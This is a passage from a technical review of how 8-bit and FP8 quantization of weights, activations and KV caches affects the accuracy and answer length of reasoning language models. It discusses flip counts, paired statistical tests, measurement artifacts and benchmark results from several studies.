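Zhang shuffled the order of the requests between runs and averaged each problem's results. Zhang then ran a permutation test, randomly swapping the labels of the two versions problem by problem, to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the observed one. The confidence intervals came from a two-level bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the problems and the runs and records how much the result varies. With three runs per side on MATH-500, the interval for a 4-bit cache on R1-Distill-Llama-8B still ran from −3.1 to +3.3 points.

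Zhang gives no p-values for single runs, arguing that such a test assumes each problem has a fixed outcome. Kübler and colleagues instead treat the randomness of a run as part of the sampling. Their approach is sound if the noise affects each problem independently, since a problem that the model solves half the time is as likely to flip one way as the other. The noise then makes real losses harder to detect but does not create false ones. A disturbance that affects a whole run, such as a server starting up in an unusual state, would break that assumption and could not be detected from a single run.

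### Flips

A flip is an item whose result changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right between two precisions. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues introduced the measure in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) after finding that most compressed models kept their accuracy to within 1% while many individual answers changed. The exception was GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, which produced few flips.

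Counting flips, the answers that change when precision changes, reveals differences that cancel out in an average. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two decision models, which pick one option from a fixed list and write no reasoning. On 31,275 questions, FP8 weights and activations changed 374 of the 9-billion-weight model's answers. Of these, 193 went from right to wrong, 129 from wrong to right and 52 from one wrong answer to another, for a net accuracy loss of 0.2 percentage points. By McNemar's test, a split of 193 to 129 is strong evidence of a real loss. Q8_0, an 8-bit format for the program llama.cpp, changed 183 answers, but 83 went from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right, so the effect on accuracy nearly cancelled out.

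A count of flips alone does not show whether a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, on 25,282 test items.

| Change from the BF16 baseline | Accuracy | Flips | p-value for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.43% | | |
| Same command run again | 42.45% | 1.31% | 0.63 |
| Different GPU model | 42.58% | 2.73% | 0.92 |
| INT8 weights | 42.32% | 4.45% | 0.21 |
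| INT8 weights and activations | 42.41% | 7.46% | 0.46 |
| FP8 weights and activations | 42.48% | 8.71% | 0.60 |
| FP8 KV cache and attention | 41.65% | 9.03% | 0.00002 |

The last two rows have nearly the same share of flips. Gains and losses were equal with FP8 weights and activations, but losses outnumbered gains with the FP8 cache. A rule that rejected any model with more than 5% flips would have rejected both.

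These p-values are computed from all the items pooled together, which can hide a loss confined to one subject. For the INT8 weights, a separate test of the largest drop on any single benchmark gave a p-value of 0.014. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of three such tests is significant, which catches more kinds of damage but raises the risk of a false alarm.

The number of flips also has to be compared with the number that occur when precision stays the same. On a subset of 2,400 questions, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that switching from BF16 to FP8 changed 51 answers in a 9-billion-weight model and 39 in a 27-billion-weight one. Restarting the FP8 server with identical settings changed 5 answers in the smaller model and none in the larger. Keeping BF16 but changing the serving program, the batch size or one kernel changed between 6 and 16 answers. A researcher who runs the BF16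 model in one program and the 8-bit model in another measures the effects of precision and program together, and these do not simply add up.

### Predicting which answers will flip

Flips cluster where the reference model was already unsure. In the 9-billion-weight decision model, 98% of FP8's flips fell on the 16% of questions where the BF16 model gave its top option a probability below 0.7. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a study of quantized reward models (which score answers in order to train other models), puts this as a formula:

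P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

Here m is the BF16 model's margin between two options, σ is the typical size of the disturbance from rounding, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to σ gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin of 3σ gives 0.1%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 89% of flips had margins below 2σ. The formula badly underestimated the flip rate for Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits when the model acted as a judge, predicting 23.6% when the observed rate was 37.6%.

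Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama assume that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that their method predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of one point.

Both formulas describe a single choice between options, but a reasoning model makes thousands of choices before it answers. The nearest equivalent to a margin is how often the model solves a problem over repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues ran the unquantized model ten times on each of 12,032 questions with a little sampling noise, and the outcome never changed for 5,604 of them. The other questions accounted for 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that an FP8 cache caused.

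### KL divergence and recovery

Researchers usually measure KL divergence by giving both models the same text. It needs no answer key and detects changes too small to alter any answer. Dutta and colleagues found that it correlates well with flips. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) relates flips to total variation, a simpler distance equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

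Neither measure shows whether the changes do harm. Almeida Felicio cites a finding by Nikolić and colleagues that KL divergence measures how much two models disagree but not which of them is right. An average over tokens can also hide a few large shifts at important points, and when both models are scored on the same text, the quantized model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Noise also affects KL divergence. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, Lu and Ni measured a floor of 0.17 to 0.22 per sequence in vLLM when only the order in which the software added numbers changed.

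Recovery is the quantized model's score as a percentage of the reference's. It is easy to read but does not show sample size. The AIME result is a recovery of 107.5%, which looks like an improvement but comes from a net difference of five problems. Averaging over benchmarks does not necessarily help. The 14B model's average over Liu and colleagues' five benchmarks rose by 1.03 points, and those five AIME problems account for 0.83 of it. Their effect is this large because AIME-120 counts as much as tests with many more questions.

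### When the measuring instrument changes

Repeated runs and paired tests do not help if quantization affects how well the scoring method works. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, express the problem as

measured change = true change + change in the instrument's error

Suppose a program looks for refusals in a model's responses. It detects a share s of real refusals and correctly passes over a share c of the other responses. If the true refusal rate is π, the program reports

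m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

If the true refusal rate π is 60%, sensitivity s is 0.8 and specificity c is 0.9, the measured rate is 52%. If quantization changes only the model's wording, so that s falls to 0.7, the measured rate drops 6 points to 46%, even though the model refuses as often as before. Error rates that stay the same at both precisions are less harmful. The measured change is then the true change multiplied by s + c − 1, here 0.7, so it looks smaller than it is, but the errors cannot reverse it or create a change where there is none.

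Abbas and colleagues tested eight models from five families, ranging from 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. They ran each model on the same items in FP16, in 8 bits with LLM.int8(), and in 4 bits with the NF4 format.

Abbas and colleagues gave six of the models 500 questions from HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one. They arranged the questions in batches in four different ways. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8 to 6.4% of the 8-bit answers and at most 0.6% of the FP16 answers. Depending on the model, it changed 57 to 119% as many 8-bit answers as moving from FP16 to 8 bits did. Repeating the same arrangement changed no answers, so LLM.int8() is deterministic, but its output depends on the batch. When a question was alone in its batch, padding it with blank tokens changed 2.2 to 5.6% of 8-bit answers in the three models tested.

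Rounding activations is enough to cause the batch dependence in LLM.int8(), presumably because a tiny numerical difference can push a value across a rounding boundary and become a full 8-bit step. When Abbas and colleagues kept the activations in FP16, the dependence disappeared in all six models. LLM.int8() also picks its outlier channels from the whole batch, which could also cause the dependence, but it remained in five of the six models when they switched that step off. NF4, which rounds only the weights, showed almost no batch dependence.

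Averages were more stable than individual answers. SmolLM2-1.7B responded to 520 harmful requests in two batch orders. In FP16, 92% of its responses were identical in both orders, but at 8 bits only 4% were. The refusal detector's result differed between orders for 35 requests at 8 bits and 1 in FP16. Yet the refusal rate was higher at 8 bits than in FP16 by 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 in the other.

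**Scoring rules.** Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit precision raised or lowered the same model's accuracy on 2,000 HaluEval questions, depending on how they scored the answers. In cloze scoring, the model sees one option at a time, and the option with the most probable text counts as its answer. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they averaged the log-probability over an option's tokens, but by a non-significant 0.8 points when they summed it. In lettered scoring, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Accuracy fell by 13.6 points under this method, or by 7.3 points when they averaged over both orders of the options.

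Small models often choose a lettered answer by its position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer was listed first and 0.5% when it was listed second. NF4 shifted this preference in all eight models, and LLM.int8() shifted it in three. Across models and datasets, the changes measured with cloze scoring and those measured with lettered scoring had a correlation of only 0.10, while noise alone would have limited it to about 0.77.

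The original keyword detector looked for refusals by searching the first 200 characters of a response for phrases such as "I cannot". On a sample that two people had labelled, it found a third of the refusals. It missed those with curly apostrophes and those that came after a long introduction. A corrected version found 80%, and by its count refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. Abbas and colleagues used the human labels to adjust for the detector's errors, and estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6. The adjustment assumes that the detector errs equally often at both precisions, and 100 labelled responses are too few to check this. At 8 bits, the models refused slightly more often than in FP16.

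The match between the models' confidence and their accuracy did not consistently improve or worsen. The largest apparent decline came from a model that had switched from answering mostly "yes" to mostly "no" on a task where its accuracy was close to chance.

These results show that measurement error can be as large as the effect of 8-bit rounding, but not that it usually is. Abbas and colleagues tested only one 8-bit method and no model above 1.7 billion weights. Models this small often score near chance and strongly favour certain answer positions. None of those tested was a reasoning model, and their responses to harmful requests stopped at 64 tokens. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's much larger decision models, restarting the FP8 server changed at most a tenth as many answers as FP8 itself did, even though batches could differ between those runs. It is an open question whether batch effects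 matter as much in a large reasoning model at 8 bits, because longer traces give small differences more chances to change a token.

### What a sound report contains

Taken together, these studies suggest what a report on a quantized reasoning model should include:

- **Configuration.** The report should state which of the weights, activations and KV cache the researchers rounded, to which format, with what scales and by what method. The reference should run in the same version of the same serving program, on the same type of GPU and with the same batch settings.
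- **Runs.** Readers need the number of runs per problem at each precision, the sampling settings, and how far the reference differs from itself across reruns and restarts.
- **Paired results.** Alongside the scores, the report should count the problems that each version alone solved and give a confidence interval for the difference. Publishing the outcome of every attempt lets others repeat the test.
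- **Scoring.** The rule for extracting and grading answers should be the same at both precisions, and people should check a sample of its verdicts at each.
- **Trace length.** The average can hide a few very long traces, so the report should also give the median and the upper tail, for the same problems at both precisions.
- **Cut-off answers.** The report should state the token limit and the share of answers that reached it, separately for each precision.

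Answers cut off at the token limit usually count as wrong. If the reference reaches the limit on 5% of problems and the 8-bit model on 8%, up to 3 points of lost accuracy could come from the limit rather than from worse reasoning. A rerun with a higher limit would show how much. The limit also lowers the measured length of traces. An answer that would have taken 50,000 tokens counts as 32,768 under the limit that Liu and colleagues used, so if rounding mainly lengthens the longest traces, the average length will understate the increase.

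## Benchmark comparisons of accuracy at eight bits

In most published comparisons, 8-bit reasoning models score within a point or two of their 16-bit originals. However, few of these studies could have detected a one-point loss, and they differ in which values they rounded to eight bits.

### Integer formats on DeepSeek's distilled models

Liu and colleagues tested seven models: QwQ-32B and six models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They rounded the weights, activations and KV cache to 8-bit integers (W8A8KV8) with three methods, SmoothQuant, QuaRot and FlatQuant. They did not test FP8. They used one scale per weight channel, one per token for activations, and one per 128 numbers in the cache. The models answered AIME-120, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench with random sampling, and the scores are consistent with a single run of each version.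 The table shows how many points each method changed the average score across the five benchmarks.

| Model | BF16 average | SmoothQuant | QuaRot | FlatQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.72 | −4.43 | +0.96 | −0.41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.30 | −1.30 | not run | +0.88 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 59.70 | −0.56 | +0.81 | −0.08 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.88 | +1.03 | −0.23 | −1.28 |
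| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.49 | −1.57 | +0.64 | +0.05 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.02 | +0.49 | +1.21 | +0.18 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 74.08 | −0.13 | −0.63 | +0.36 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that 8-bit quantization lowers accuracy by less than one point, but they judge each model by its best quantization method. The best method scored higher than BF16 on all seven models, by 0.84 points on average, and selecting the highest score can by itself explain that gain. If three equally accurate methods each had a random error of about 1 point, the highest of their scores would be about 0.85 points above the true score on average.

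An operator has to choose a method before seeing the results. Liu and colleagues recommend FlatQuant, which several of them helped to develop, for rounding weights and activations together. It changed the average score by −0.04 points over the seven models, and the worst change for any one model was −1.28 points. Over all 20 combinations of model and method, the mean change was −0.20 points, with ten gains and ten losses.

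Noise could have produced nearly all of these changes. Suppose the two versions of a model disagree on a fifth of the problems in AIME-120, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench and on a twentieth of those in the two easier tests. The difference between their five-benchmark averages would then have a standard error of about 1.2 points. Apart from SmoothQuant's result on the 1.5B model, the typical (root-mean-square) change in the table is only 0.8 points.

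SmoothQuant's loss on the 1.5B model is probably real, though smaller than 4.43 points. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with scales calibrated on two other text collections. The average was 46.11 with one and 46.97 with the other, compared with 44.29 in the main table and 48.72 for the BF16 model. On MATH-500, both recalibrated versions solved 79.8% of the problems, 23 fewer than the BF16 model. In *Deployment-ready reasoning with quantized DeepSeek-R1 models*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) also found that their FP8 and INT8 versions of the distilled models recovered nearly all of the original accuracy at every size except 1.5B, where the INT8 version recovered 97%. Since QuaRot and FlatQuant lost little or nothing on the 1.5B model, the choice of INT8 method seems to matter more when the model is small.

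Single comparisons of this kind often fail to replicate. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* tests FlatQuant at W8A8 on what appears to be the same 7B model. The average score fell from 63.5 to 61.7, whereas Liu and colleagues had found a gain of 0.88. Most of the fall came from AIME, where accuracy dropped from 45.6% to 40.0%, a difference of five answers in 90. In the same table, a version with 4-bit weights scored 65.2, above BF16. Verma retracted a similar result for a 4-bit format. One run had suggested that BF16 was 6.7 points better on AIME 2024, but over four runs the 4-bit model averaged 52.5% and the BF16 model 50.0%, a difference well within the noise.

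### Task difficulty and training method

Liu and colleagues report that quantization lowers accuracy more on harder tasks, but their evidence comes from lower precision than 8 bits. With everything in 4 bits, the distilled 32B model lost 4.2 points on AIME-120, 1.4 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. Their 8-bit results do not follow this pattern. Averaged over the methods and the six larger models, W8A8KV8 raised the AIME-120 score by 0.6 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.1. If 8-bit rounding errors made long answers wrong much more often than short ones, the AIME-120 score should have fallen most.

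Liu and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was more fragile than the distilled model of the same size. With 3-bit weights, QwQ lost 15.0 points on AIME-120 and the distilled model lost 10.0. With a 3-bit cache, the losses were 16.7 and 8.3. They speculate that reinforcement learning produces specialized skills that are easier to disturb. At 8 bits, QwQ scored slightly above its BF16 version with all three methods. The order can reverse even at 4 bits. With FlatQuant at W4A4KV4, QwQ lost 0.8 points on average and the distilled model lost 2.3. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which differ in more than their last stage of training.

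Huawei's openPangu models allow a more direct test of whether long reasoning makes INT8 riskier, because the same model can answer with or without it. *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* (2025) compares INT8 and FP16 versions on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. With INT8, the 1B model scored 4.3 points lower on HumanEval when it answered directly, but 1.2 points higher in slow-thinking mode. The 7B model in slow-thinking mode scored 0.6 points higher on HumanEval and 2.3 points higher on MBPP. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the changes on it amount to between one and seven answers. The results give no sign that reasoning makes the INT8 models worse, but a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

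### FP8 weights and activations

The largest set of FP8 results comes from models that answer without long reasoning. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama-3.1 family and calls FP8 weights and activations "effectively lossless". According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), which summarizes that work, INT8 lost 1 to 3%. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a review of published results for models of 9 to 20 billion weights, puts both 8-bit formats within 0.77 points of BF16 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On another test in that review, one model gained 1.83 points with fixed FP8 scales and lost 3.05 with scales computed for each input, which shows how much a single score can vary.

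Fewer results are available for reasoning models, but they are similar. The model card for Neural Magic's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-FP8-dynamic* lists scores of 50.83% on AIME 2024, compared with 49.25% for the original model, and 90.24% on MATH-500, compared with 90.18% for the original.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares a reasoning model focused on Indian languages with a version converted to FP8 after training, using 32 benchmarks. The FP8 version averaged 0.06 points higher, scoring better on 17 benchmarks and worse on 15. Only three scores changed by more than 2 points, all on tests with at most 541 items. Scores fell slightly on two coding tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and on translation and summarization in Indian languages.

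The developers left out a 33rd benchmark, IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The FP8 model gave an empty response to 11.7% of its prompts and the BF16 model to 10.3%. Counting the FP8 model's extra failures as lost points would have changed the overall average by only about 0.04. The omission could still hide a small rise in the share of answers that never finish, which would barely affect an average over 32 tests.

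Some 8-bit combinations of format and method do worse, so good results with one format may not carry over to another. In microscaling formats, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale restricted to powers of two. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) reports that openPangu-Embedded-7B kept only 95.8% of its reasoning score at W8A8 with a variant of FlatQuant. Its average over three tests was 78.1, which implies a loss of more than 3 points.

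### Agents with FP8 models

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested models as agents that search files, process spreadsheets and query databases. The benchmark fills each of 19 task templates with random values 30 times, and Roig ran most models on all 570 items eight times. Roig also compared five models with their FP8 versions on the same type of AMD chip, always without extended reasoning.

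| Model | Full precision | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.6% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 60.0% |

For Llama 3.3 and the two smaller Qwen3 models, the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, and Roig describes the Qwen3 gains as slight but significant. Those intervals cover only the variation between runs, so a constant difference in software would look like an effect of FP8. Roig used different versions of vLLM for different models. At full precision, Qwen3-32B scored 59.7% on an Intel chip, 1.9 points below its score on the AMD chip, so changing the hardware and software moved its score about as much as FP8 did.

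Scores on individual tasks changed much more than the averages. In one task, the model had to find two words at given positions in a text file. Qwen3-235B succeeded 57.9% of the time at full precision and 40.0% in FP8. When the FP8 model wrote code, it succeeded 98% of the time, as reliably as at full precision, but it wrote code in only 41% of attempts, down from 59%. In the other attempts, it mostly tried to count the words without code, which failed. On a database task with six facts to find, the FP8 model did better, scoring 71.7% compared with 56.2% and 58.8% in two sets of full-precision runs.

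Each version made at least 240 attempts, so gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. FP8 may have changed the approach the model tended to take, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others, leaving no overall loss. But Roig also had to divide the FP8 model among the chips differently, so rounding may not be the only cause. An operator whose agents do only one kind of task could see a gain or loss that a broad benchmark would average out.

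### FP8 caches on long answers and long prompts

Kübler and colleagues tested FP8 in the KV cache separately from FP8 in the rest of the model. They ran two reasoning models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 (a mixture-of-experts model) and the newer Qwen3.5-27B, in all four combinations of BF16 and FP8 for model and cache. They ran AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench ten times each, and GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 five times each. Answers were often tens of thousands of tokens long. They set all cache scales to 1.0, which they regard as the worst case.

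The FP8 cache lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's scores by at most 1 to 2 points. The lowest recovery was 97%, on GPQA-Diamond with the BF16 model. On Qwen3.5-27B, no score changed by more than 0.7 points, and the lowest recovery was 99%, on AIME 2025. Repeating the Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking tests on newer NVIDIA chips with different attention software gave average differences of about a point or less.

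These repetitions make the study stronger than a single-run comparison, but it is still too imprecise to detect a one-point loss. If a typical GPQA problem has a run-to-run variance of 0.1, as when a model solves it about 89% of the time, five runs per side leave a standard error of 1.4 points in the difference. With the same variance, ten runs per side on AIME's 30 problems leave a standard error of 2.6 points. The results rule out a collapse on long answers and make a loss of 5 points or more unlikely.

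Signs of a loss were clearer with long prompts. Kübler and colleagues used MRCR, which tests whether a model can retrieve a particular passage from a very long conversation. Qwen3.5-27B recovered its full score over prompts of up to a million tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B recovered 97 to 98% over prompts of up to 128,000. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, tested up to 256,000 tokens, recovered 94% with BF16 weights and 98% with FP8 weights on the older chips, and 93% and 96% on the newer ones. All four figures are below 100%, which suggests a real loss of a few percent, although this model's scores were also erratic with a BF16 cache.

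Kimi-K2.5, which uses a different type of attention, scored lower with an uncalibrated FP8 cache at every prompt length. The error bands overlapped, but Kübler and colleagues consider the drop systematic and recommend calibrating the scales in such cases. These results come from a version of vLLM in which they had already fixed an arithmetic fault that had ruined long-context accuracy.

*A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques, compared an FP8 cache with TurboQuant, a method that stores the cache in as few as 3 bits and converts it back to BF16 for the attention arithmetic. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the FP8 cache recovered more than 98% of the average reasoning score and a 4-bit cache about 96%, while 3-bit keys lowered accuracy by about 20 points. On MiniMax-M2.7, which has 230 billion weights, FP8 recovered more than 99%, while 3-bit keys lowered scores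 by up to 8 points on the hardest tests. The tests showed no serious damage from the 8-bit cache, and the drops with 3-bit keys show that they can detect such damage on long answers.

Both cache studies come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Two of the seven people who wrote the FP8 study work for AWS, which sells cloud services for running models. The other five, and everyone who wrote the TurboQuant study, work for Red Hat, which sells products built on vLLM. An independent test of the same size would carry more weight, and the setting is easy to reproduce because FP8 caching requires only one option when starting vLLM.

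### SplitZip's contrary results

Guo and Joshi (2026), in *SplitZip*, report much larger losses. They worked on systems where one machine processes the prompt and sends its KV cache to another, which generates the answer. Storing the cache in FP8 would halve the data to send. To show why they preferred a lossless compressor, they compared BF16 with FP8 (E4M3) for the prompt's cache only.

The table's last column gives the smallest whole numbers of correct answers that produce the published percentages. Guo and Joshi do not report the sample sizes.

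| Test | Model | BF16 cache | FP8 prompt cache | Counts that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 | Qwen3-32B | 43.61% | 42.11% | 58 and 56 of 133 |
| LongBench-v2 | Qwen3-32B, 4-bit weights | 40.60% | 39.10% | 54 and 52 of 133 |
| LongBench-v2 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 51.56% | 46.88% | 33 and 30 of 64 |
| LongBench-v2 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.81% | 28.13% | 21 and 18 of 64 |
| LiveCodeBench Hard | Qwen3-32B | 50.00% | 35.71% | 7 and 5 of 14 |

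If these counts are right, the 14.3-point drop on LiveCodeBench Hard is a net loss of two problems out of 14. Even if FP8 lost two problems and gained none, the two-sided p-value would be 0.5. The sample could also be a larger multiple of 14, but with 28 problems the lowest possible p-value would still be 0.125. With 42, it would reach 0.03 only if FP8 lost six problems and gained none.

**Number of runs.** Guo and Joshi report no repetitions or error bars for these scores, so differences of two or three answers could be ordinary variation between runs. But all five comparisons went the same way, which would happen by chance about once in 16 times if they were independent. They are not fully independent, because two of them use the same model with different weights, probably on the same questions.

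They do not say how they scaled the cache. A lack of calibration could have hurt these particular models, but it does not explain the losses by itself, because Kübler and colleagues used none and saw much smaller losses on long answers. The problem could also be specific to the Qwen3 family or its software, since Qwen3-14B, a close relative of Qwen3-32B, failed with an FP8 cache in Verma's tests.

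**Task difficulty.** LiveCodeBench Hard contains only the hardest problems, whereas Kübler and colleagues reported a single score for all of LiveCodeBench. A large loss on hard problems should still have lowered that score noticeably. If a third of the problems were hard and the model lost 14 points on them, its overall score would fall by nearly 5 points, more than the 1 to 2 they observed. AIME 2025 is also difficult, and it showed no such drop. The models differ, though, so these results do not rule out a problem in Qwen3-32B.

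Guo and Joshi's use of FP8 also makes it hard to attribute the coding result to gradual error. They rounded only the prompt's part of the cache, and a programming problem is usually a short prompt followed by a long trace. Kübler and colleagues rounded the whole cache and also did the attention arithmetic in FP8. Less rounding should not cause a much larger loss unless something else is wrong.

The drop from 50.0% to 35.7% is therefore most likely due to small samples. Ten runs on the full set of hard coding problems, with the scales stated, would settle the question. The LongBench-v2 results deserve more attention, because Kübler and colleagues also found losses on long prompts, including in a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Running the full benchmark of 503 questions would help clarify the results.

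### What "lossless" means

Researchers use "lossless" for at least three different standards. SplitZip is lossless in the strict sense, since its decompressor restores every bit of the BF16 cache, so the model computes exactly what it would have without compression. However, SplitZip makes the cache only about 1.3 times smaller, while rounding to 8 bits makes it 2 times smaller. Rounding meets the strict standard only if every number already fits the smaller format.

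A second standard sets a limit on the drop in benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues call a drop of up to 1 point in the average lossless, 1 to 3 fair and 3 or more risky. The study of microscaling formats uses recovery, the percentage of the original score that the model keeps, and counts anything below 97% as risky. The same one-point drop leaves a recovery of 98.7% for QwQ-32B but only 97.9% for the distilled 1.5B model. A one-point drop also adds proportionally more mistakes when the original score is high. A model that falls from 96% to 95% on MATH-500 makes a quarter more mistakes.

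The third standard is that the loss lies below measurement noise, as in the summary of Llama-3.1's FP8 results. Weak tests meet this standard more easily, so a study also needs to state how large a loss it could have detected. For an FP8 cache on long reasoning, the work by Kübler and colleagues supports a claim of roughly this form: two models lost no more than a few points on ordinary exam-style tasks.

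None of the benchmark standards rules out flips. Qwen3-235B in FP8 would count as lossless by Roig's average despite its failures on the word-finding task.

### Choosing a reference for a model trained in FP8

When developers train a model in BF16 and convert it to eight bits afterwards, the BF16 version is the reference, and running both versions on the same tests measures the effect of the conversion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such conversion. The model's developers rounded the finished BF16 weights to the nearest FP8 value, with one scale per output channel, and used no calibration data or further training. The FP8 version also rounds activations, with one scale per token, and quantizes the KV cache.

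A model trained in FP8 may have no 16-bit original. Training software commonly keeps a more precise master copy of the weights to accumulate small updates, but it rounds the weights to FP8 before each use. If the developer publishes only the FP8 weights, converting them to BF16 does not restore the detail lost in rounding. BF16 can represent every E4M3 value, so the conversion mostly writes the same rounded numbers in a larger format.

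Comparing such a BF16 copy with the published model measures only the effect of rounding activations, and of rounding the cache if its precision also differs, because the weights in both have already been rounded to 8 bits. Equal scores would therefore not show that 8-bit weights preserve accuracy.

File sizes help to identify these models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists MiniMax-M2.7 at 230 billion weights in 214.3 GiB, or 8 bits per weight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights in 148.7 GiB, averages about 4.5. The "unquantized" baseline for MiniMax-M2.7 in the TurboQuant study therefore probably had 8-bit weights and a BF16 cache. The model's recovery of more than 99% is evidence about FP8 caching, not about the accuracy lost by storing weights in 8 bits.

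To measure how much accuracy low-precision training loses, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once at low precision and once at higher precision. This is very expensive for the largest models, and two training runs can produce different abilities for reasons unrelated to precision. Verma made a small comparison of this kind by fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight model in both FP8 and BF16. The BF16 version was 1.1 points better on GSM8K. In thinking mode, fine-tuning lowered the score by 10.8 points in FP8 and by 23.6 in BF16. A gap that large in favour of the coarser format is more likely to reflect unstable training than a benefit of FP8, but it would take several training runs in each format to tell.

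## Studies of reasoning length and of how quantized models go wrong

A reasoning model can keep its accuracy after quantization and still cost more to run, because it may need more tokens to reach the same answers. Most 8-bit results show no such increase in tokens. Some models with 3-bit or 4-bit weights produce much longer traces, and most of what researchers know about how quantized reasoning fails comes from those models.

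### Trace length at eight bits

Liu and colleagues plotted the average output length of their models on each benchmark and found that the W8A8KV8 versions' outputs were close in length to those of the BF16 versions. They give no exact figures, and their limit of 32,768 tokens could have hidden some growth in the longest traces.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues at Meta, gives exact figures for four of the same models, also rounded to W8A8KV8 with FlatQuant. The token limit must have been higher in this study, because one of its 3-bit models averaged 38,793 tokens on LiveCodeBench. The averages below weight AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench equally.

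| Model | BF16 average, tokens | W8A8KV8 average, tokens | Change | Range over single benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11,248 | 11,497 | +2.2% | −2.9% to +4.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,988 | 8,915 | −0.8% | −5.8% to +5.3% |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 9,551 | 9,480 | −0.7% | −3.3% to +3.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 8,502 | 8,172 | −3.9% | −9.3% to +2.4% |

The 8-bit traces were longer in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and shorter in the other 12. The largest change, a 9.3% fall for the 14B model on AIME, could easily be noise. If repeated answers to one AIME problem have a standard deviation of 5,000 tokens, the difference between two single runs on 90 problems would have a standard error of about 750 tokens, or 6% of the average trace.

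*Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* compares Huawei's openPangu models with INT8 weights and activations to the same models in FP16, and measures output length in words instead of tokens. Length changed little in most settings, whether the models reasoned at length or answered directly. In the paper's sample answers from the 1B model, the INT8 version worded its explanations differently but wrote equivalent code.

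Nazari and colleagues measured the effect of an 8-bit recurrent state, which the model has to round again after every token. With stochastic rounding, the change in median answer length ranged from −2.7% to +5.5% across three models and four benchmarks. On a fifth benchmark, RULER, one model's median fell by 4.8%, but that was a single token out of 21. The largest increases were on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On AIME, which had the longest answers, all three medians fell slightly, so the increase does not seem to get worse as answers get longer.

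### A rounding rule that lengthened answers

Nazari and colleagues got very different AIME results when they instead rounded the same 8-bit state to the nearest value. Each row of the table covers 1,920 answers, with a limit of 65,536 tokens.

| Model | Recurrent state | Average tokens | Reached the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 32-bit | 29,927 | 12.5% | 82.3% |
| | 8-bit, stochastic rounding | 30,362 | 14.3% | 79.5% |
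| | 8-bit, nearest rounding | 46,437 | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 32-bit | 12,106 | 1.4% | 51.2% |
| | 8-bit, stochastic rounding | 12,470 | 1.9% | 48.4% |
| | 8-bit, nearest rounding | 30,136 | 23.9% | 40.3% |
| Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B | 32-bit | 22,565 | 16.6% | 63.6% |
| | 8-bit, stochastic rounding | 22,121 | 16.5% | 62.6% |
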